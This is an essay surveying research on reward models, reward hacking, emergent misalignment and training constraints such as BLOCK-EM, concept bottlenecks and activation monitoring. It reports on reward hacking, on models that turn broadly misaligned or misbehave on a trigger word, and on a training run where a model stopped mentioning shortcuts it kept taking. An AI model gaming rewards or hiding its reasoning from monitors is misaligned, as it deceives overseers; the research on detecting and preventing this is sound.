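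The post also cites a study in which four components of a model's activations, accounting for about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. A commenter added research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing bad code, makes it behave badly in other ways too. One or a few directions in the model's activations often control this behavior. Another commenter objected that such directions show only how a trained model *indicates* goodness, not how complicated goodness is. A model might have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number, because the number is informative only to a mind that already has the concept.

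### Values already in the model

Pretraining on human writing may provide that concept. Young (2026) calls this the latent value hypothesis in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a language model on its own judgments of its answers, guided by a written set of principles called a constitution. This improves the model, which is puzzling because the constitution seems to be the only new information. Young argues that the model already represents human values but makes little use of them when it writes, and that the constitution brings them into its judgments.

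In Young's simplified model, values and preferences are directions in the space of activations. True safety is v* = (1, 0). The model's ordinary writing follows w = (0.1, 0.995), which is almost unrelated to safety, since most text has nothing to do with values. The constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). Training adds this to w:

w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305)

The cosine similarity between the model's direction and true safety rises from 0.1 to 0.63. A constitution that activated (−0.8, 0.6) would lower it to −0.40. Young suggests that a constitution might activate a harmful direction by accident, by emphasizing authenticity or not being preachy.

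Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Young cites Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controls refusals in 13 chat models and that this direction exists even before safety training. Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF became less effective when they replaced a large judge with smaller ones, as one would expect if larger models represent values better. But both findings also fit the view that models represent what people *say* is harmful. Young acknowledges that the constitution might activate a proxy that merely satisfies the prompt.

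The model also assumes that more of a good quality is always better. Warmth towards a user is good up to a point and then becomes flattery, so no single direction improves every answer. Young shows that the analysis fails in such cases. The analysis also doesn't explain how the wording of a constitution selects a direction, and Young reports no new experiments.

### What would test these hypotheses

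The post on low-dimensional values proposes asking people to make many comparisons that involve values, then measuring how well the first N predict the rest. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. The later comparisons should involve new kinds of situation, because a narrow set of questions could produce the same levelling off even if values were complicated.

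To test the latent value hypothesis, researchers could measure the direction that each of many constitutions activates before training, and use it to predict which constitutions will help and which will do harm. They would need cases where someone has established whether the answer benefited the user, independently of whether it pleased anyone. They could also compare how many labels a model needs to learn to judge benefit with how many it needs to learn an arbitrary rule of similar complexity. If it needs only a handful for benefit but thousands for the rule, it probably learned most of what it needs to judge benefit during pretraining.

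Which answers are labeled may matter more than how many, since even a million labels on answers that do both would not distinguish pleasing the rater from helping the user.

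## Constraints on reward models and reinforcement learning agents

Developers usually collect labels about values as comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The standard loss turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

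loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

When the two answers score equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets higher scores without giving better answers. Suppose raters slightly favour long answers, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. If the answers in the preference data differ in length by at most 200 words, correctness always outweighs length, and the reward model looks accurate. But the policy can write a wrong answer with 600 extra words, which scores 1.2 and beats a short correct one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025)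 point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same kind would not help, because the raters' bias is in the data.

A constraint on a reward model might prevent this, but researchers can't tell from the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. They have to train a policy against the reward model and see what the policy learns to do.

### Scores built from named concepts

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model that computes its score from ten named concepts:

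r(x, y) = w₁(x) × c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) × c₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Each c is the answer's score on one concept, and each w is the weight given to that concept for this prompt. The concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For a question about a drug dose, the weights might be 0.8 for correctness, 0.2 for readability and 0 for the rest. Anyone could then see from the weights and concept scores why a correct but unreadable answer would score 0.8 and a readable but wrong one would score 0.2.

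Laguna and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better on each concept. Collecting ten judgments for every pair from human raters would be expensive, so they also studied which labels are most useful to collect. Their best rule chooses the labels with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two versions of the model are equally plausible. If both give a 50% chance that the first response is more honest, the label provides no information about which version is right. If one version gives 90% and the other 10%, the label provides about 0.53 bits. With this rule, the accuracy of the concept scores rose faster than with random choice, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

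Laguna and colleagues mention that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to leakage, but they did not measure it in their own model, where graded scores and joint training make it possible. Their experiment was also poorly suited to detecting leakage. They generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the concept labels, so the list of concepts was complete by construction and leakage could do little to improve the model's predictions. Real raters also respond to things that are not on the list, and a "helpfulness" score could then absorb their taste for flattery. Researchers could test for this by measuring leakage using real raters' choices. They could also train a policy against the model, which Laguna and colleagues did not do.

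One side result is relevant to the idea that pretraining already supplies concepts of value. The main experiments used Llama 2, which came out before UltraFeedback. With the newer Llama 3, the activations already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra concept labels hardly helped. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was pretrained on the data set. It may instead represent such concepts better, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

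### Quality, length and the rater's choice

Other researchers leave the definition of quality largely to the preference data and try to remove what should not count. They start from a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another:

quality → true reward → rater's choice

length → rater's choice

The second line is the bias. Style, formatting or an agreeable tone can appear there instead of length. An ordinary reward model learns to predict the rater's choice, so it picks up both influences, but the developer wants it to learn only the first.

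The property the developer wants is counterfactual invariance: an answer's score should equal the score that the same answer would have received at any other length. Testing this directly requires pairs of answers that differ in length and in nothing else, and these are very hard to write. Wang and colleagues therefore impose a weaker condition that follows from invariance if their graph is right, namely that scores are statistically independent of length. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty:

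loss = preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the averages of any one function over two sets of scores, where the function comes from a family of smooth functions. It can detect a difference in spread even when the two sets have the same average. The same penalty works for other features if the developer names them and can measure them in each answer.

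Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. For example, a reward model could give short answers 1 point for being correct and long answers 1 point for being flattering. If half the short answers are correct and half the long ones are flattering, the scores have the same distribution in both bins, and the penalty is zero. But making a short, correct, unflattering answer long would still lower its score from 1 to 0.

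The penalty can also apply to a good reward model. If 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, a model that scores only correctness gives long answers higher scores on average. In the graph, quality and length are independent, which excludes this case but isn't always true of real answers. A second, conditional version of the method compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. If raters always choose the correct answer, this version doesn't penalize a model that scores only correctness.

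### Policies trained with the penalty

Wang and colleagues trained policies, starting from Llama 3 8B. In their test of sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 were sycophantic for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

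This is a large drop, but a low score on this measure doesn't mean that the phrase became rare. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt would score only about 22%. In the prompts, the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt about it, so agreeing with the user is accurate. The experiment therefore tested whether the policy dropped a stock phrase, not whether it would contradict a user who was wrong.

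In another test, the researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. Both versions of the penalty did very well on restaurant reviews. For the concept "price", the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71% to 99%. The conditional penalty also reduced bias on film reviews, but average accuracy on those that mention the concept fell from about 74% to 58%. Low bias is weaker evidence of success at that accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random also has no bias. The basic penalty raised accuracy on film reviews to 88% but removed less of the bias.

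The results for discrimination and length were more modest. On questions that varied a person's age, race and gender, the average measure of discrimination fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the basic one. Neither penalty is consistently better, and the developer has to choose between them without knowing which will work better. For length, a stronger penalty made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, and policies trained with the penalty won more comparisons against the starting model than policies trained with a simple deduction for length.

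### Pairs labelled as ties

A developer can only penalize dependence on features that someone has thought of. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this limitation with Crome, a method that requires a list of the features that should affect the reward but not of those that shouldn't.

A language model first names the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. A long and a short explanation of how to boil an egg are equally useless as answers to a question about the French Revolution, so the pair gets the label "tie". With Δ for the difference between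 the two scores, the loss for a tie is:

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Here σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that prefers longer text whatever the question will score the two texts in these pairs unequally when their lengths differ, which raises the loss.

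A reward model could satisfy every tie and still lack the invariance that the developer wants, for example by giving all irrelevant answers the same score and rewarding length only in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a more direct kind of tie, in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. They found these rewrites imperfect, because changing the content also changes features such as length. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Ties that used the rewrites did best on reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant material without changing the meaning.

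On RewardBench, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome improved reward models that score one answer at a time from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier data augmentation method, reached 83.5%. For models that compare two answers directly, Crome reached 87.8% and RRM 82.5%. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, the Crome model that scores single answers reached 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

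These models were still far from invariant to changes that should make no difference. The accuracy of the Crome model that compares answers directly was about 20% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was about 22% lower.

In the main experiments, Srivastava and colleagues had a fixed language model write several answers and let the reward model choose the best, rather than training a policy against the reward model. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Crome's lead grew with the number of answers, which is encouraging because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that exploits a rare flaw in the reward model. But all of these answers came from the fixed model. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards answers that the original model would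 almost never produce, so it is a much harder test of a reward model.

Like internal coherence maximization, Crome gets its standard of quality from a language model, so it would pass on any bias toward flattery in that model.

### A split representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, constrain the representation itself and need no list of either kind. Their CausalRM divides the reward model's internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. The training objective for the encoder, which produces the two parts, is:

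loss = preference loss + λ₁ × KL(causal part) + λ₂ × KL(non-causal part) + λ₃ × reconstruction error − λ₄ × adversary's loss

The KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, as in a variational autoencoder. The reconstruction term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation. The adversary is a small network trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

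This objective does not guarantee that the "causal" part contains only causal features. The adversary removes information about preferences from the *non-causal* part, and only the KL term limits what the causal part may contain. If raters favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term still requires the model to store length somewhere, so it ends up in the causal part, which determines the score. The method can separate features that predict the rater's choice from those that don't, but the bias in the causal graph is among the features that predict it.

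The measured results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then tested the reward models on answers in which the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points in an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 in CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier design that has an information bottleneck but doesn't split the representation, lost 4.0 points, so limiting information may account for much of the benefit. CausalRM's scores on maths solutions also varied very little with length.

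Yang and colleagues also trained policies. For maths, they started from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured true success by the share of problems it solved.

| Reward model | Comparisons it ranked correctly | Problems the trained policy solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
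| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM ranked solutions almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but training against it made the policy much worse at maths. The predicted reward and the true success rate diverged sharply during training, the usual sign of reward hacking. A bottleneck that protected a reward model against a planted phrase therefore did not protect it against a policy trained to maximise its scores.

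CausalRM avoided this collapse and had the best results, though its lead was small over GoalRM, which learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected answers and doesn't split it. In open conversation, the judge, another language model, preferred the CausalRM policy 55% of the time and the ordinary policy 12% of the time. That comparison can't show whether the CausalRM policy served users better or only pleased a different rater.

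### Answers that fit the question

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add a training signal that does not come from raters. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, using four answers to each prompt so that the quirks of any one answer tend to cancel out. They then use the reconstruction error to train the reward model, so that the model favours answers from which the prompt is easy to recover. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

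The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling the answers raters had chosen from those they had rejected. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their signal adds something to the preference labels. It also means that the signal measures whether an answer is on topic, which a flattering answer can easily be. They had to switch the term off in some cases, because a proper refusal of a harmful request can look less relevant than a dangerous answer that complies.

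### Pong and the wrong paddle

A game-playing agent usually gets its reward from the game, with no raters to bias the reward, but the agent can still learn to pursue the wrong thing. In the video game Pong, an agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game moves that paddle to track the ball, so their vertical positions are 99.6% correlated.

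The researchers found this with agents that choose actions through a series of bottlenecks. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose an action from these relations, and the researchers convert this network into a decision tree that a person can read. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

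To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The bottleneck agents fell to the level of random play, and so did conventional deep networks trained on the screen images. The standard tool for inspecting such networks highlights the parts of the image that influence a decision. It had not revealed the problem, because it had marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

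Without human correction, the bottleneck agent learned the same shortcut as the conventional one, despite its named concepts. The bottleneck helped only once a person read the tree and removed the opponent from the list of objects. After retraining without it, the agent could play both versions of the game. Its average score in ordinary Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected bottleneck agent and 16.4 for the conventional network, so scores in the original game would not have revealed the difference.

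Approval can track benefit in preference data much as the opponent's paddle tracks the ball in Pong, but correcting a reward model by deleting a concept would be harder. Pong has only a few objects, and Delfosse and colleagues used software that reads their positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, so there were no learned concept scores that could leak information about other concepts. Deleting the opponent also removed nothing the agent needed. The ten concepts for UltraFeedback don't include "approval", and if a model's "helpfulness" score contained some approval, deleting that score would remove the helpfulness too.

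Named concepts also let people write new rewards, with mixed results. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to do that instead. An extra reward for moving towards the joey led the bottleneck agent to complete the level. In a skiing game, the researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the two flags of each gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags and collect the reward. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. The concepts made the failure easy to understand, but the researchers had not foreseen it when they wrote the first reward.

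### Human-like similarity

A reward model or agent also needs to apply what it learns about one case to others, and how it does this depends on which cases are similar in its representation. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) examines whether agents learn human values more easily if they judge similarity as people do.

Their agents predict the value of a new action from the values of similar ones. In a simple case with two known actions, the prediction is:

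prediction = s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, t is the similarity between the two known actions, and s is the new action's similarity to each of them. Suppose an agent has learned that stealing money scores −2 and stealing candy scores −1, and the similarity between these two actions is 0.5. If it represents stealing a bicycle as having a similarity of 0.6 to both, it predicts a score of −1.2 and has good reason to avoid it. If that similarity is only 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and might steal the bicycle.

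The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions and had people rate each one from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. People also judged how similar the actions were. Each agent received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose among ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating. It learned on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further learning. They measured how human-like a table was by its rank correlation with people's similarity judgments.

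Agents with more human-like tables generally earned higher rewards and took fewer actions that people considered bad, both while learning and on the new actions. Moving each table gradually towards the human one also improved performance for every model. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, since models with human-like similarities might also differ in other ways. The clearest exception was the scale for how difficult an action is, where human-like similarity had no significant effect on performance on the new actions. When the reward was the number of characters in a description, the human table was not the best one, so its advantage depends on what the agent has to learn.

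Two further experiments add less support than they seem to. In simulations, the rank correlation between human-like similarity and reward was 0.65 to 0.75, but Wynn and colleagues computed the correct similarities from the morality scores, so they had in effect given agents with accurate similarity tables information about those scores. The researchers also had nine chat models play a text version of the game. In that version, the correlation was only 0.1 for reward and −0.16 for immoral actions, partly because most of the models took fewer than one immoral action on average.

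People can constrain the form of a representation by judging how similar actions are, without saying which actions are good. Collecting these judgments takes a lot of work, since 50 actions make 1,225 pairs, so in practice a developer would want a model whose similarities are already human-like. Human-like similarities don't determine which values an agent learns. If pleasing answers got higher ratings than useful ones, these similarities could help the agent learn to please from fewer examples.

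## What happens to a constraint as training continues

Most constraints have to hold while training keeps changing the representation, and the training data may favor representations that violate them. A fixed table of similarities is an exception, because the agent cannot change it.

Suppose two internal features can make a model favour bad answers, and the first is ten times as effective as the second:

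y = a + 0.1 × b

Both start at zero, and the data reward bad answers through the loss (1 − y)². With gradient steps of size 0.1, ordinary training raises y to 0.90 in ten steps, almost entirely by raising a. If a strong penalty holds a at zero, y is only 0.02 after ten steps, and the constraint seems to work. But b keeps growing, raising y to 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.86 after 1,000. The penalty stays at zero throughout because it measures only a. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck, the information ends up somewhere the constraint doesn't cover.

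### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have seen this happen in language models while trying to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) credit the discovery of emergent misalignment to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions and expressed racist and sexist views.

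The training data fit two lessons equally well, "write bad code" and "give bad answers", but models learn the broader one. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, attribute this to becoming bad in general taking a smaller change to the weights, and being more stable, than becoming bad only at code.

### Blocking 20 features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to let a model learn to give wrong financial advice without becoming misaligned on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of such advice. After one epoch (one pass through the examples), the share of misaligned answers to 29 unrelated test prompts rose from 0% to 40%.

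To find the features responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of the model's 32 layers:

1. They compared the original and misaligned models on a separate set of 44 prompts, and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They pushed the original model along each feature's direction to see whether it began to misbehave, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it improved.
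3. They tested the best candidates at many strengths, ruled out strengths that made more than 10% of answers incoherent, and selected the 20 features with the strongest effects.

They then trained the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is:

penalty = max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activation in the model during training, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2, an activation of 5 adds 9 to the penalty, and an activation of 1 adds nothing. For features whose activation falls with misalignment, the penalty swaps z and z₀.

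Misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21% when the penalty's weight λ was 1,000. At 100,000 they fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing all the layers above layer 20 left about 3% of answers misaligned, with hardly any extra incoherence. The model still learned to give wrong financial advice, as intended. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data, such as legal advice and insecure code. Across six kinds, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average at a λ of 13,000.

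Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most worked only partly, so the causal tests in the second and third steps mattered. The number of features also mattered, since misalignment dropped sharply only once the penalty covered about 13 features.

### Why misalignment came back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, although the penalty had stayed near zero throughout. They considered three explanations:

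- The features had changed their meaning, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing.
- The model was using other directions in layer 20, which the penalty did not cover.
- The layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, had learned to restore the bad behaviour.

To test the last explanation, they froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so its return did not require changes to those layers.

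They also used activation patching on the model that had become misaligned again. As the model generated each token, they replaced its layer-20 activations with those of the original model on the same text. This removed the misalignment completely, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had the weights they had learned, so they could not produce the behaviour without a signal already present by layer 20.

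A new search of layer 20 then found 20 features that could still control misalignment. They were weaker than the original 20, averaging 14% rather than 24% on a score that adds the misalignment a feature can cause to the misalignment it can repair. Penalizing 100 old and new features together kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. This is good evidence that the model had switched to unblocked directions, much like the switch from a to b.

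The evidence that the features kept their meanings is weaker. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 well, but good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature means what it did before. Patching doesn't show this either, because it replaced everything in the layer. The penalty also covers only the answers in the training data, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the blocked features stayed inactive on other prompts.

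Blocking more features delays the problem, but the data still reward the bad answers. Self-Other Overlap also constrains a single layer and might fail the same way if training kept rewarding deception. A reward model trained on the choices of raters who like flattery would face similar pressure if a developer blocked its flattery features.

### Other regularizers and their costs

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Such a company wants to prevent emergent misalignment without stopping customers from teaching the model harmless new tasks. The defences were:

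- a *KL penalty*, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original model's;
- *LDIFS*, which penalizes the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer;
- *persona vectors*, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training. If the data would push the model 5 units in that direction and the developer has already added 5, the weights have less reason to change. After training, the developer stops adding it;
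- *inoculation prompting*, which does something similar in words by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant;
- *interleaving*, which mixes in ordinary, well-behaved examples, here 5% extra. An improved version selects examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. The misalignment figures are averages over four kinds of bad training data. The other columns show accuracy on harmless tasks: algebra in which the symbols have swapped meanings, questions in Faroese, and school maths taught by reinforcement learning.

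| Defence | Misaligned answers | Swapped algebra | Faroese | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 37.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 38.5% | 40.3% | – |

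The KL penalty prevented most emergent misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra, where the original model would almost never give the right answers. The penalty did not hurt performance in Faroese, so it is uncertain how much it would hurt performance on realistic tasks. Persona vectors prevented slightly more misalignment and did no harm in ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, however, they left the model worse at maths than it was before training, when its score was 66.3%. The model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the added direction may have made those answers worse.

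LDIFS is the only defence in the table that directly penalizes changes to the representation, and it gave almost no protection. It also left the model's narrow bad behaviour almost unchanged, so the penalty may have been too weak. Kaczér and colleagues found all these methods very sensitive to their settings, and most of the figures come from single runs.

They preferred selected interleaving, which changes the data instead of constraining the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM balanced safety and learning better than KL penalties, inoculation prompting and persona-style steering, but they did not compare it with interleaving.

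Some defences may also stop working later, or work less well than they appear to. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the KL penalty. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For example, models trained on a mixture that included malicious fish recipes misbehaved when a prompt concerned the sea or contained the word "fish". Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. A test of general questions could miss such behaviour, so the low misalignment figures for interleaving may be underestimates.

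### Removing directions during training

BLOCK-EM discourages the model from strengthening a feature. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. For a direction v of length 1, the activations h become:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Concept ablation removes the component of h along v, so if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model has to learn the task without v, even if using v would lower the training loss. A penalty with a finite λ only discourages using the direction. But BLOCK-EM lets a feature stay at its original strength, which does less damage if the feature also has good uses. In BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu select features automatically by their effect on misalignment, whereas in concept ablation people decide in advance which concepts to remove.

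*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked sparse-autoencoder features while fine-tuning a model of clinical text. Blocking features that reflected artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

Like BLOCK-EM, concept ablation covers only the directions on its list. In the example with two features, removing feature a completely would still let feature b grow at the same rate as before. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not include concept ablation in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would remain effective for longer.

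### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a penalty can change that text without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning.

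*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details of the accident from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model discuss shortcuts less, though it did not necessarily cause the increase in shortcuts. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

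Like an internal representation, written reasoning is something the model produces on the way to an answer and can compute the answer from. But it is not a bottleneck, because at every word a transformer can also draw on its activations from earlier in the text, which can carry information it never wrote down. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for safety researchers because they can read it. A penalty on the reasoning can destroy that advantage by teaching the model to leave things out.

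The comparison with BLOCK-EM is therefore only partial. Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed that their features controlled the bad behaviour, and holding those features down reduced it for an epoch. The penalty in Google's run applied to the model's account of its behaviour, which the model could change while continuing to take shortcuts.

### Monitoring without a penalty

Developers can also measure a representation during training without penalizing it, so the model has no direct incentive to hide what they are measuring. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along seven directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and used the shifts to predict how often it would give misaligned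 answers.

The predictor was tested on 468 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) from data sets that were not used to fit it. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning before or just as the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold.

Harmless fine-tuning can also move the activations a long way, so the monitor has to use the pattern across all seven directions as well as the size of the shift. It may need recalibrating for a new architecture or a longer training run. The choice of directions matters too, because a monitor that measured only BLOCK-EM's penalty would have given no warning when misalignment returned.
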